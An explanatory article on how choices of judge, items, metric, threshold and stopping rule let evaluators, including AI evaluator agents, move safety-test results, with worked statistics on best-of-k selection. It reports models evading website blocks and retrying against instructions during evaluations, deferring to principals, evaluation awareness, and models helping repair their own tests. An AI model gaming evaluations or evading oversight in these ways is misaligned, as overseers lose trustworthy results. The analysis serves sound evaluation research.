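# Evaluator degrees of freedom when AI agents choose which safety checks to run

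## What an evaluator decides, and why it matters when the evaluator is an AI

A safety evaluation is a test of whether an AI model does, or could do, something harmful. Decisions about whether to release the model, to whom, and with which safeguards depend on the result. The company that built the model runs most of these tests, though outside bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute run some. Developers publish the results in a system card, a long report released with the model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from February 2026, specialist teams test the model for dangerous capabilities and write a report. Another team criticises the report, and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive then choose the level of protection.

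Evaluator degrees of freedom are the choices that an evaluation leaves to whoever runs it and that can change the result. People used to make these choices, but now an evaluator agent often does. An evaluator agent is an AI system that picks, runs, scores or reports the tests of another model, called the target model.

### From answers to a verdict

A judge, which is a model or a program, labels each of the target model's answers safe or unsafe. The evaluator uses the labels to compute a metric, such as the share of unsafe answers, and compares it with a threshold, the value at which the verdict changes from pass to fail. If there are several scores, an aggregation rule combines them into one, for instance by taking the average or the worst.

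Suppose a company will release a model only if it gives harmful help on at most 5% of dangerous requests. The company has an evaluator agent run the test and lets it choose the requests, the judge and how to count the results. The agent sends 200 requests and its judge labels 12 of the answers harmful, so the model fails with a rate of 6%.

The agent could have used a judge that labels an answer harmful only if a person could act on it, which might have found 9 harmful answers out of 200, or 4.5%. It could have left out 20 requests for facts that any chemistry textbook contains. If 4 of the 12 harmful answers were replies to those requests, 8 out of 180 would remain, or 4.4%. Or it could have counted a partly helpful answer as half a harmful one. If 6 of the 12 were partly helpful, the total would again be 9.

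One complete set of such choices is a specification. Two options for each of three choices make eight specifications, and in this invented case seven of them pass. A specification is defensible if a competent reviewer who saw only that specification would accept it, and most reviewers would probably accept any of these. Equally sensible choices, such as a stricter judge or more cleverly worded requests, would have raised the score. This becomes a problem when the agent reports one specification and the reader doesn't know which others were available.

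How an evaluator counts successful attacks can determine whether a model passes a test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (one model, released with stricter and looser safeguards) includes a test in which an attacker plants malicious instructions in what the model sees while it operates a computer. The attacker had 200 tries at each of 14 scenarios. Two tries succeeded, each in a different scenario, and the *System Card* reports both the share of tries that succeeded (2 of 2,800, or 0.07%) and the share of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded (2 of 14, or 14%). With a 5% threshold, the model would pass on the first count and fail on the second. Which count is right depends on whether a real attacker gets one try or hundreds.

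### Forking paths

Psychologists gave the problem its name. Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn, in *False-Positive Psychology* (2011), wrote of "researcher degrees of freedom", and showed by simulation that a few ordinary choices about data and analysis can make a nonexistent effect look real far more often than the accepted 5% of the time. A related word is p-hacking, which means trying analyses until one gives the wanted statistical result and reporting that one. (The p is the p-value, the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no effect.)

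In *The Garden of Forking Paths* (2013), the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken argued that the usual error rates can be wrong even for the many researchers who honestly run only one analysis. Let *y* be the data, φ the analyst's choices and *T*(*y*; φ) the result. Someone who p-hacks computes *T*(*y*; φ₁), *T*(*y*; φ₂) and so on, and keeps the best. Gelman and Loken were concerned with someone who computes a single result but chooses φ after looking at *y*, which makes the result *T*(*y*; φ(*y*)). The usual error rates assume that the choices would have been the same with other data, but this person would have made different ones, each of them reasonable.

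The evaluator agent can fall into this without trying a second version. It reads the 12 harmful answers, notices that 4 of them repeat textbook facts, and removes the textbook requests. It has a good reason to remove them, but it looked for problems only among the 12 answers that counted against the model. It never reread the 188 that counted in the model's favour, where a careful reader might have found a few harmful ones. If the 12 answers had been different, it would have noticed something else about them.

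In one respect, safety evaluation is more vulnerable to the evaluator's choices than psychology is, because a developer usually wants to find nothing, and a weak test with dull requests and a lenient judge will reliably produce that result. Psychologists usually want to find an effect, so a false finding requires noise that happens to look like one.

The Opus 4.6 card contains something close to a forking path. Anthropic had set benchmark scores below which it could easily rule out that a model needed the next level of protection for autonomous AI research. Opus 4.6 roughly reached those scores. Anthropic then based its decision mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic was open about the switch and kept its formal threshold of full replacement, but it changed the deciding evidence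 after the scores came in. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, made a similar complaint about the biological tests of a later model. He agreed with the company's decision but wanted to know what higher number would have changed it.

Psychology and medicine have developed several remedies. Preregistration is a dated, unalterable record of hypotheses, methods and decision rules, made before anyone can see the results. In a multiverse analysis, researchers run all the defensible specifications and report every result. In a specification curve analysis, they plot such results in order of size, show the choices behind each, and run a statistical test on the whole set.

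### Three routes to a favourable result

A favourable result is the one that the evaluator or its principal (whoever the evaluator works for) would like, usually that the target model passes. An evaluator agent can get this result by deliberately trying specifications until the model passes under one of them. This leaves traces, because the discarded runs are in the logs.

Deference leaves fewer traces, because the agent picks up what its principal hopes for, leans that way at each choice, and may do only one run. There is some evidence that current models defer in this way. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was more likely than other recent Claude models to follow system prompts (standing instructions from whoever deploys the model) that asked it to assert things it had elsewhere called false, if it judged that the falsehood would do little harm. The examples were claims such as that the moon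 landing was faked, so the finding only suggests that models might do the same with evaluation results.

The choice can also be innocent, when the agent isn't aiming for a particular result and the question has no obvious answer. People who tested Claude Fable 5 in 2026 faced such a question when safeguards blocked some of their prompts before they reached the model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that testers using the model's programming interface could either score a blocked task as a failure or have an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer instead.

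The decision can matter a great deal. In a later test of planted instructions in coding tasks, Anthropic reported that 9.26% of attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded, although Opus 4.8 had answered 95% of the requests. No attack succeeded among the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The 9.26% rate is more relevant to someone evaluating the product, and the zero rate to someone evaluating the model. However, the safeguards had let those 369 requests through, so they may have been easier.

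All three routes concern the evaluator. A separate problem, which researchers call evaluation awareness, arises when the target model behaves differently because it recognises a test. This distorts *y* itself. If the model in the 5% example refuses dangerous requests only when it detects a test, all eight specifications will use the same answers, which make the model look safer than it is, and publishing all eight will not help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the model's behaviour changed only moderately when researchers altered its internal activity to make it less aware of being tested.

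### What changes with an AI evaluator

The plainest difference between an AI evaluator and a human one is price. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) lists the company's newest model at $8 per million tokens (fragments of words) read and $40 per million written. Suppose the evaluator agent wants a second judge to label its 200 answers, and each answer takes 1,000 tokens to read and 100 to label. The reading costs $1.60 and the labeling $0.80, for a total of $2.40, and the work takes minutes. Trying a new counting rule costs 3.6 cents if the agent reads 2,000 tokens of results and writes 500 tokens of code. A human expert might need most of a day to relabel the answers, and that tedium used to limit how many versions anyone tried.

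An AI evaluator also gives a fluent reason for every choice. When Anthropic monitored its internal use of Opus 4.8, it found rare cases, fewer than one in 10,000 completions, in which the model tried to get round a block on certain websites during evaluations. In one, the model conceded in its written reasoning that "this is getting into evasion territory", then argued that the task was legitimate and the block was probably a misconfiguration. In other rare cases, the model retried after a certain error despite instructions not to. It reasoned that stopping would waste good results, though it acknowledged that the author of the instructions had foreseen the error. A reviewer who read only the model's reasons might well have approved these choices.

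The third difference is that the evaluator may be the tested model or a closely related one. This is now routine, for example in automated audits. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in 2025, works roughly as follows. A person writes short descriptions of scenarios. An auditor model takes one and talks with the target model over many turns, playing the user and anything else the scenario needs, such as an email system. When one approach isn't working, the auditor goes back in the conversation and tries another. A judge model then reads the transcript and scores it for traits such as deception or cooperation with misuse.

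Anthropic's in-house audit follows the same plan on a larger scale. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran about 4,100 sessions from roughly 2,100 scenarios, most of them handwritten, and scored each session on several dozen traits. The auditors were the previous model (Mythos 5) and a variant of it without safeguards. Mythos 5 was also the judge. Because the judge scores every transcript on nearly every trait, relevant or not, the company warns that the absolute scores mean little and are mainly useful for comparing models. Such an audit has no natural threshold like the 5% line, so somebody has to decide how much worse than the last model is too much.

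To test whether AI judges are more lenient towards related models, Anthropic had models grade bad transcripts twice, telling them once that Claude was the author and once that another company's model was. Mythos 5.1 was more lenient towards Claude by a tiny 0.1 points out of 10, and Mythos 5, the judge in the audit, had shown no clear bias. The test covers only leniency in scoring, however, and an auditor also decides where to probe.

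### What Anthropic has disclosed

In the Opus 4.6 card (under "On evaluation integrity under time pressure"), Anthropic wrote that its staff had used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the infrastructure for the model's own evaluation, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. A misaligned model, meaning one with harmful aims, could use that position to influence the tools meant to measure it.

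The company judged the risk small because it thought models trained by its current methods were unlikely to have dangerous, coherent aims of that kind, and because it had found no evidence of them in Opus 4.6. It added that teams in a hurry may accept code changes they do not fully understand, and that it was working on mitigations.

The second reason is partly circular, because some of the evidence comes from evaluations that the model may have helped to repair. Testing by outsiders, including the UK AI Security Institute, reduces this circularity somewhat. A larger gap is that both reasons address only sabotage. A model with no hidden aims can still defer to a team that wants to ship, or settle an open question in the convenient direction, and the paragraph doesn't address either possibility.

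Neither the Opus 4.8 card of May 2026 nor the Fable 5.1 card of September lists a section under that heading. Instead, both include a review of Anthropic's alignment assessment by another Claude model with access to many internal discussions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, contains a similar review of the company's risk assessment.

The results of these reviews depend heavily on the set-up. For the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic had to tell the reviewer, Claude Mythos Preview, to avoid earlier reviews; without that instruction, it found the review for the previous model and produced nearly the same text. Anthropic also stated in the prompt that it hoped to have written "a broadly accurate summary", though it asked the reviewer to identify misrepresentations and omissions too. The reviewer still objected that the draft played down one worrying trend, the model's speculation about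 how graders would score it, even though no evaluation had tested specifically for the behaviour that such speculation might lead to.

Mythos 5 reviewed the draft of the Fable 5.1 card. It found the draft accurate and candid, but wrote that its reservations "concern selection rather than accuracy". The draft reported two observations only in aggregate, although they were similar to an incident that the card describes in full. It also omitted one borderline audit result and some known gaps in the audit's coverage. Anthropic replied that it needed third parties' permission to describe the two observations, that the borderline result was within noise, and that the main gap under discussion, behaviour too rare to measure, was inherent in behavioural testing. Each answer is reasonable on its own, but an outsider cannot count how many other reasonable omissions there were.

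## The choices inside a safety evaluation and how far each moves the score

In the invented example of the 5% rule, three choices produced eight specifications. A real evaluation leaves many more choices open. The table lists the main ones in the order an evaluator reaches them, each with two defensible options. "Safety score" means any score that rises as the model looks safer. The directions in the table are tendencies, and some reverse for particular models.

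| Choice | Tends to raise the safety score | Tends to lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Simulated tools | Working tools in a sealed environment |
| Items | The whole set, easy items included | Only items that separate models |
| Scaffold and tools | One agent with few tools | Several agents with many tools |
| Access | Web search off | Web search on |
| Attempts per item | One | Ten, and any harmful answer counts |
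| Judge's rubric | Harmful if the answer gives usable detail | Harmful if the model answers at all |
| Grading scale for toxicity | 1 to 7 | −3 to 3 |
| Partial answers | Count as safe | Count as harmful |
| Unreadable verdicts | Leave out | Count as harmful |
| Metric | Share of tries that succeed | Share of scenarios with any success |
| Threshold (changes only the verdict) | Compare the measured rate with 5% | Compare the top of its error range with 5% |
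| Aggregation | Average of the benchmarks | Worst benchmark |
| Stopping | After 20 attacks per scenario | After 200 attacks per scenario |
| Reporting | One overall score | A score for each kind of harm |

### Which risks and which benchmarks

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 40 benchmarks that test whether AI agents behave safely when they can use tools, and compares twelve models' results on four of them. AgentHarm asks the agent to carry out harmful tasks. AgentDojo and InjecAgent plant malicious instructions in the data the agent reads. ODCV-Bench gives the agent a performance target and counts how often the agent breaks ethical, legal or safety rules to meet it.

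To see whether the four benchmarks rank models alike, they used a statistic called Kendall's *W*. Rank the models on each benchmark, then add up each model's ranks. If the benchmarks agree, one model collects all the low ranks and another all the high ones, so the totals spread widely. If they disagree, the totals bunch together. With *m* benchmarks, *n* models, and *S* the sum of the squared differences between the totals and their mean,

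*W* = 12*S* / (*m*²(*n*³ − *n*)),

apart from a correction for ties. Identical rankings give 1 and equal totals give 0. The result was *W* = 0.10 with *p* = 0.94, which is no evidence of agreement.

That number is based on far fewer than 40 benchmarks. One model had no AgentHarm score, which leaves four rankings of 11 models, and InjecAgent hardly ranks them because ten of the 11 scored exactly zero. Four random rankings give a *W* of 0.25 on average, and with 11 models *W* must reach about 0.46 to be significant at the 5% level. A test this small could miss moderate agreement between the benchmarks.

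Some models' results reversed from one benchmark to another. Grok 4.20 was the least safe of the 11 models on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had unsafe scores of only 0.04 and 0.06 on AgentHarm, but every AgentDojo attack against them succeeded. No attack succeeded against either model on InjecAgent, which tests the same kind of attack as AgentDojo.

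The perfect AgentDojo scores are odd and may reflect a scoring error. Li, Fung and colleagues calculated attack success as one minus AgentDojo's security score, and they attribute the result to very capable agents following every instruction, including planted ones. But if the security score already counted successful attacks, the AgentDojo ranking would be reversed. A recalculation from the published, rounded scores gives a *W* of about 0.19 (*p* ≈ 0.67) with AgentDojo as they ranked it, and about 0.56 (*p* ≈ 0.01) with AgentDojo reversed. Nothing in the paper shows that this mistake happened, but the conclusion about all four benchmarks depends on the direction of the AgentDojo scale.

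A larger body of data comes from Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, who collected the answers of 192 models to eight safety benchmarks. Item response theory is a method from exam design. It treats the chance that model *m* passes item *j* as

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*ⱼ(*θ*ₘ − *b*ⱼ))),

where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* the item's difficulty, and *a* how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark. Then, for the 134 models with complete scores, they looked for a few underlying factors that would account for the differences. A single factor, which one might call "safety", explained 47% of the variance. Three factors explained 77%, and they named these refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

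Models that scored well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench tended to score badly on OR-Bench-Hard, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. The first two benchmarks reward a model for refusing harmful requests, while OR-Bench-Hard rewards it for answering harmless requests that look harmful.

The three-factor result is weakened by the fact that the factors line up with the kinds of scorer. Every benchmark in the refusal group uses a language model as its judge. The two truthfulness benchmarks use a classifier and a text-similarity model, and the two contextual-harm benchmarks search the answer for set phrases. Some of the apparent differences between kinds of safety may therefore come from the scoring. The conflict between HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard is less affected by this problem, since both use language-model judges.

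### Items, tools, access and attempts

An evaluator that can't run a whole benchmark has to pick items. In the same study, a random set of 25 items estimated the full refusal score with a typical error of 0.062 on a scale from 0 to 1. Picking the 25 most informative items cut the error to 0.047, which is still enough to move a model across a 5% threshold. Someone who wanted a misleading result could also use the item difficulties to choose 25 respectable-looking items that nearly every model passes.

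Experiments reviewed by Li, Fung and colleagues suggest that tools and scaffold can have very large effects. In one, removing a single tool reduced the rate of scheming (covertly pursuing a goal against the user's wishes) from 59% to 3%. In another, attacks succeeded 62.5% of the time against a single agent and 83.7% against a group of agents under a central coordinator. Realism also seems to matter. The safest agent failed 23.9% of the time on ToolEmu, where a language model imitates the tools, whereas agents on OpenAgentSafety, which has real tools, behaved unsafely in 50–86% of the tasks that gave them an opening. The tasks also differ, so realism accounts for only part of that gap. The route of an attack can matter too. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026), moving the same malicious text from a tool's output to its description reversed which model was safer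 in 35 of 78 pairs. Question format is another choice, and a preregistered study of 60,112 responses, described later, measures its effect.

Most evaluators use a model through its programming interface (API), while most of the public uses a chat window. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.3 Instant 401 questions through both, with and without web search, three times each. The questions came from BBQ, a test of social bias, and SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test about safety.

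| Share of correct answers | API | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ, search off | 81.9% | 79.1% |
| BBQ, search on | 77.8% | 75.9% |
| SafetyBench, search off | 88.5% | 85.9% |
| SafetyBench, search on | 80.6% | 84.4% |

Scores from the API and the chat window differ by only two to four points, but on SafetyBench, which route looks safer depends on the search setting. An evaluator who preferred either route could defend it, because API results are easier to reproduce and the chat window is what people use.

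A model's responses to the same prompt can also vary by chance. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models 20 times each, at four temperatures (a setting for how random the output is). A judge labelled every response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once for 18–28% of the prompts. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single attempt matched the verdict from all 20 attempts 92.5% of the time. Larger models may be more consistent. Wherever labels vary, an evaluator that counts a prompt as failed after any harmful answer will report a higher failure rate than one that uses the majority label.

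### The judge

Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, split each of five benchmarks into its prompts and its scorer, which includes the judge model, its instructions, the rubric and the scale. They ran all 25 combinations of prompts and scorer on 13 open models. They reused the same responses for every scorer, so for a given set of prompts only the scoring differed.

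On the prompts of the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark, the benchmark's own scorer labelled 97% of responses unsafe, while the scorer from JailbreakBench labelled 12% unsafe. The first counts almost any answer as a failure, while the second requires specific harmful detail. The range is still 12% to 45% without the ForbiddenQuestions scorer, which is arguably no longer defensible because it relies on an old, small judge model and can barely tell models apart. Across the experiment, changing the scorer moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did (a median standard deviation of 0.155 against 0.099). The scorer had the larger effect for only eight of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive.

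Even rewording the judge's instructions can change the score. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) tested 12 wordings with the same judge model and the same definition of harm. The judge scored six models' responses to the 400 requests in HarmBench. DeepSeek V3's harmful rate was 20.3% when the instructions began "Assess AI responses for potential harmfulness" and 37.5% when they began "Determine whether AI responses contain harmful content". Across all 12 wordings, its rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. With a 5% threshold, three of the six models would pass under some wordings and fail under others.

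The paper's appendix recomputes the spread for one model, GLM-5, and gets 6.4 points where the main text has 18.6, so the individual figures deserve some caution. Most of the movement comes from copyright requests, where the rate shifted by 39.6 points, compared with 4.3 points for chemical and biological requests and none for harassment. If an evaluator dropped the copyright items, the choice of wording would matter much less, though 4.3 points is still a lot next to a 5% threshold.

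In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested ten judge models with several prompts and scales, and their results are more reassuring. Judges marking answers right or wrong against a reference answer were correct 96.5% of the time on average, though this figure is probably too high because the standard of correctness came partly from the judges' own majority. Leniency, the share of a judge's errors that favour the answer, varied much more, by up to 56.1 percentage points between models. But because judges made errors on only 3.5% of items, a 56-point shift in leniency moves the final score by about four points. That would rarely change the result of a comparison between very different models, but it could easily decide a close one.

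An evaluator agent can cite published research for either a coarse or a fine grading scale. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 people and six models score 150 items on three scales. Agreement between people and models was highest on the 0–5 scale, at 0.853 (1 means identical scores), compared with 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found instead that fine scales, such as 0–100, came slightly closer to human ratings than coarse ones. They also found that judges overrated toxicity on a scale from −3 to 3, perhaps because they read zero as "neutral" and not as the midpoint.

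### From labels to a verdict

Some answers fit neither the "safe" nor the "harmful" label. In Larsen's detailed test of Llama 3.1 8B, 5.9% of responses complied fully and another 10.9% gave limited information with warnings. The model's harmful rate is therefore 5.9% if partial answers count as safe and 16.8% if they count as harmful.

The software sometimes can't read the judge's verdict, as happened with 4.6% of the verdicts in Zhang's experiment. Suppose a model has the same share of unreadable verdicts and the judge rates 3% of its other answers harmful. The model's harmful rate is 2.9% if the unreadable verdicts count as safe and 7.5% if they count as harmful. Evaluators usually leave them out, which gives 3% but assumes that the judge fails equally often on harmful and harmless answers.

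The choice of metric affects which failures count most. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79% rely on pass/fail rates, while only 36 distinguish between degrees of harm. They propose multiplying the share of requests a model answers in each harm category by how common those requests are in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku answered 19.4% of requests involving violence and extremism and 15.2% of those for sexual content. The formula turns these into 0.15% and 0.90% of all conversations, which reverses the order. (The paper's table gives different figures for these two categories, which don't follow from the formula.) The weighting makes sense for everyday harms, but it would be a poor choice for requests such as help with a biological weapon, which are so rare that even a model that always helped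 would score close to zero.

Combining benchmark scores into one number can hide a conflict between the benchmarks. A model that refused everything would score 100% on three tests of refusal and 0% on a test of needless refusal. Its average would be 75% and its worst score 0%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out that an unweighted average gives extra weight to whatever several similar benchmarks measure, and that a model can raise it by refusing indiscriminately. Using the worst score avoids that, but then a single noisy benchmark can determine the result.

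With a threshold of 5%, the evaluator also has to choose whether the measured rate or the top of its confidence interval must be below 5%. If 9 out of 200 answers are harmful, the measured rate is 4.5% and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.4% to 8.3%. The model passes if the evaluator uses the measured rate and fails if it uses the top of the interval.

When to stop matters most in tests that search for weaknesses. In Anthropic's test of planted instructions, two attacks succeeded. If each success was equally likely to come at any point in the 200 tries at its scenario, an attacker who stopped after 20 tries per scenario would have had an 81% chance of missing both. The report would then have shown no successful attacks in 280 tries across the 14 scenarios, and the testing would have looked thorough.

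### Noise, bias and different questions

Some of these differences would shrink if the evaluator ran more items or more attempts. The label changes that Larsen found between random seeds are mostly this kind of noise, and so is the error from randomly drawing 25 items. Someone can still exploit the noise by running a test several times and keeping the best result, but averaging removes it.

Averaging doesn't remove bias. In Zhang's experiment the wordings came in four groups of three, and in every group the third wording gave DeepSeek V3 its highest rate. Grading more items with that wording would not make the judge less strict. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, offers a way to separate bias from noise, using a regression in which each score depends on who graded the answer, which model wrote it, and the combination of the two.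 The grader term measures how much stricter one judge is than another, and the combination term measures whether a judge favours particular models. The paper's examples use simulated data, so they demonstrate the method but don't show how biased real judges are.

Other choices change what the evaluation measures. Whether to test a model through its API or its chat window is partly such a choice. Encarnación and colleagues found that, on BBQ without search, two answers to the same question disagreed about 9–10% of the time when they came by the same route and 13% of the time when they came by different routes. So most of the disagreement between routes is noise, and a smaller part is a real difference between the two products. A company that builds on the API and a regulator concerned with the public's chat window would each be right to want a score for the product in question.

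Evaluators can't tell from names alone whether two benchmarks measure the same thing. Khan and Hadfield-Menell checked this with a test borrowed from psychology. If two benchmarks measure the same harm, their rankings of models on that harm should agree more than one benchmark's rankings on different harms do. Fraud benchmarks narrowly passed, with an average correlation of 0.84 between benchmarks and 0.81 between harms within a benchmark. For privacy, the correlations were 0.29 and 0.69, so the rankings depended more on the benchmark than on the harm it was supposed to measure. For example, some scorers flagged any substantive account of how a data breach exposes people, while others flagged only usable steps. With 13 models the analysis is exploratory, but it suggests that two conflicting privacy scores may both be accurate measures of different things.

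One response is that the variety is useful. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend reporting distinct abilities separately, because a model that scores well on HarmBench and badly on OR-Bench-Hard is probably refusing too much, and a buyer would want to know that. On this view, Grok 4.20's contradictory rankings reflect real differences among its abilities, and the only mistake would be to hide those differences by averaging the rankings.

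Khan and Hadfield-Menell see this variety as a danger. They argue that when the law requires an evaluation but doesn't specify what counts as valid evidence, developers keep "substantial discretion" over prompts, scorers, thresholds and what to report. If the published scores for GPT-5.4 are accurate, its developer could truthfully report that no planted instruction succeeded on InjecAgent without mentioning AgentDojo, where all of them did.

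Whether a selection of benchmarks is justified depends largely on whether the evaluator settles the claim before seeing the scores. If the claim is that a model resists planted instructions, AgentHarm is irrelevant but the other two benchmarks are both relevant, so the evaluator needs a reason for leaving either out that would hold whatever its score. If the claim is only that the model is "safe", almost any selection will fit it. The argument that variety is useful also doesn't justify choices that only add bias. For example, a judge is stricter when its instructions begin with "Determine whether" than when they begin with "Assess", but this difference reveals nothing about DeepSeek V3.

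## Calculating how often a failing model can be made to pass

Suppose the model in the 5% example really does give harmful help on 6% of dangerous requests, so it ought to fail. The evaluator agent draws 200 requests at random, and the model passes if at most 10 of its answers are harmful. The average is 12, but some draws produce fewer. If the answers are independent of each other, the probability of exactly *j* harmful ones is

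C(200, *j*) × 0.06^*j* × 0.94^(200 − *j*),

where C(200, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* answers out of 200. Adding this up from *j* = 0 to *j* = 10 gives 34.07%. So an honest evaluator who runs one test will pass this model about a third of the time.

An agent that may draw five independent sets of requests and report the best will pass it far more often. Let *q* be the chance that the model passes on one set. It fails on that set with probability 1 − *q* and on all *k* sets with probability (1 − *q*)^*k*, so the chance that it passes at least once is

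1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*.

With *q* = 0.3407 and *k* = 5, the chance that a failing model passes at least one set is 87.54%. With two sets it is 57%, and with ten it is 98%. The same calculation applies when someone, such as a competitor, wants the model to fail. A model with a true rate of 4% fails a single test 18% of the time and at least one of five tests 63% of the time.

### The best of several scores

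Choosing the best result also distorts the score. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured rate and the true one, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) for a true rate *p* and *n* requests. Here it is √(0.06 × 0.94 / 200), or 1.68 percentage points. If scores follow a normal curve, the best of *k* independent scores is on average 0.56 standard errors below the true rate for *k* = 2, 1.16 for *k* = 5, 1.54 for *k* = 10 and 2.25 for *k* = 50. The first few tries therefore produce most of the distortion. With ten tries, a model with a true rate of 6% gets an average best score of 6 − 1.54 × 1.68, or about 3.4%. The exact binomial figure is 3.56%, a little higher because counts of harmful answers have a shorter tail below the average than above it.

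In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran simulations on a benchmark of 500 items where every version of a system had the same true score, 59.6%. Reporting the best version's score inflated the result by 1.5 points with three versions, 3.1 with ten and 4.0 with 50. When one system had 50 versions and an equally good rival had three, the system with 50 had the higher reported score in 94% of the simulations.

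Something similar happened on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people vote between two models' answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) counted 27 private variants that Meta tested there shortly before releasing Llama 4. To test how much scores vary by chance, the researchers entered the same model twice without telling the organisers. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance could explain the gap, but anyone allowed to withdraw the lower score would still have benefited.

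*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates this luck and subtracts it. The method starts from a table of every model's result on every task. It repeatedly draws a smaller random set of tasks, finds the winner on that set, and records how far the winner's score exceeds the same model's score on the full benchmark. The correction is the average excess over thousands of draws, scaled to the size of the full benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, it lowered the two leaders' scores from 79.2% to 78.3%. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. In a test that chose winners on half of the tasks and checked them on the other half, the correction cut the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

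The method requires item-by-item results for every candidate specification, including those that weren't selected. Someone who receives only the selected specification from an evaluator agent can't use the method.

### Versions that share the same answers

Drawing fresh requests is the simplest case. More often, an agent will keep the same answers and change the judge, the exclusions or the counting rule. The resulting scores are correlated, so picking the best of them raises a failing model's chance of passing less than picking from the same number of fresh draws would.

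Suppose any two of the scores have correlation *r*. Each score can then be written as

scoreᵢ = truth + SE × (√*r* × *Z* + √(1 − *r*) × *E*ᵢ),

where SE is the standard error, *Z* is luck that all versions share, and *E*ᵢ is luck peculiar to version *i*. All of these are independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Picking a version does nothing to *Z*, which is the same whichever one the agent picks. The agent can only look for a favourable *E*ᵢ, so the expected gain shrinks by a factor of √(1 − *r*). With ten versions and *r* = 0.8, the factor is 0.447, the gain falls from 2.6 points to 1.2, and the best score is about 4.8%. That is still under the threshold. The chance that at least one of five such versions passes is about 55%, compared with 87.5% for five independent sets.

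The best-known calculation of this kind is in *False-Positive Psychology*. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) simulated 15,000 samples with no real difference between groups of 20 people, and counted how often at least one analysis was significant at the 5% level.

| What the researcher may choose | False positives |
|---|---|
| A. Either of two related outcome measures, or their average | 9.5% |
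| B. Whether to add 10 people per group if the first test finds nothing | 7.7% |
| C. Whether and how to take account of gender | 11.7% |
| D. Which of three experimental conditions to compare | 12.6% |
| A and B | 14.4% |
| A, B and C | 30.9% |
| All four | 60.7% |

Crossing all the options gives at least 72 analyses of each sample. If those were independent, 97.5% of samples (1 − 0.95^72) would produce at least one false positive. Because they are correlated, the actual figure is 60.7%, about what 18 independent analyses would produce, but that is still twelve times the nominal 5%. To show that this can happen with real people, Simmons and colleagues used similar freedom in an experiment to "find" that listening to a Beatles song had made students nearly a year and a half younger (*p* = 0.04).

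He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration*, gave eleven language models ten rounds to revise their analysis of randomised experiments with no true effect. The models saw the estimate after every round and chose which analysis to report. They reported a false effect 11.1% of the time, whereas ten independent tests, each with a 5% false positive rate, would produce at least one false positive 40% of the time. Their first analyses, made before they saw any result, found a false effect 7.5% of the time, so searching added less than four percentage points. The increase may be small because ten revisions of one analysis on the same data are bound to be highly correlated. Some models may also have declined to report their most striking result, and the error rate alone can't separate the two explanations.

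### More requests remove luck but not bias

The standard error falls with the square root of the number of requests. With 2,000 requests it is 0.53 points, and the 6% model passes a single test about 3% of the time and at least one of five tests about 14% of the time. Xu and colleagues turn this relation into a rule for planning a benchmark. In the 5% example, about 1,340 requests per set would keep the expected gain from choosing the best of ten independent sets below one point.

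Requests count in full only if their results are independent. Benchmarks often contain many paraphrases of a few templates, and a model that fails on one paraphrase is likely to fail on the next. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies a standard correction from survey statistics, dividing the number of requests by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of paraphrases per template and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With ten paraphrases per template and *ρ* = 0.1, 200 requests provide about as much information as 105 independent ones. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation, but clustering always makes a failing model more likely to get a clean result by luck.

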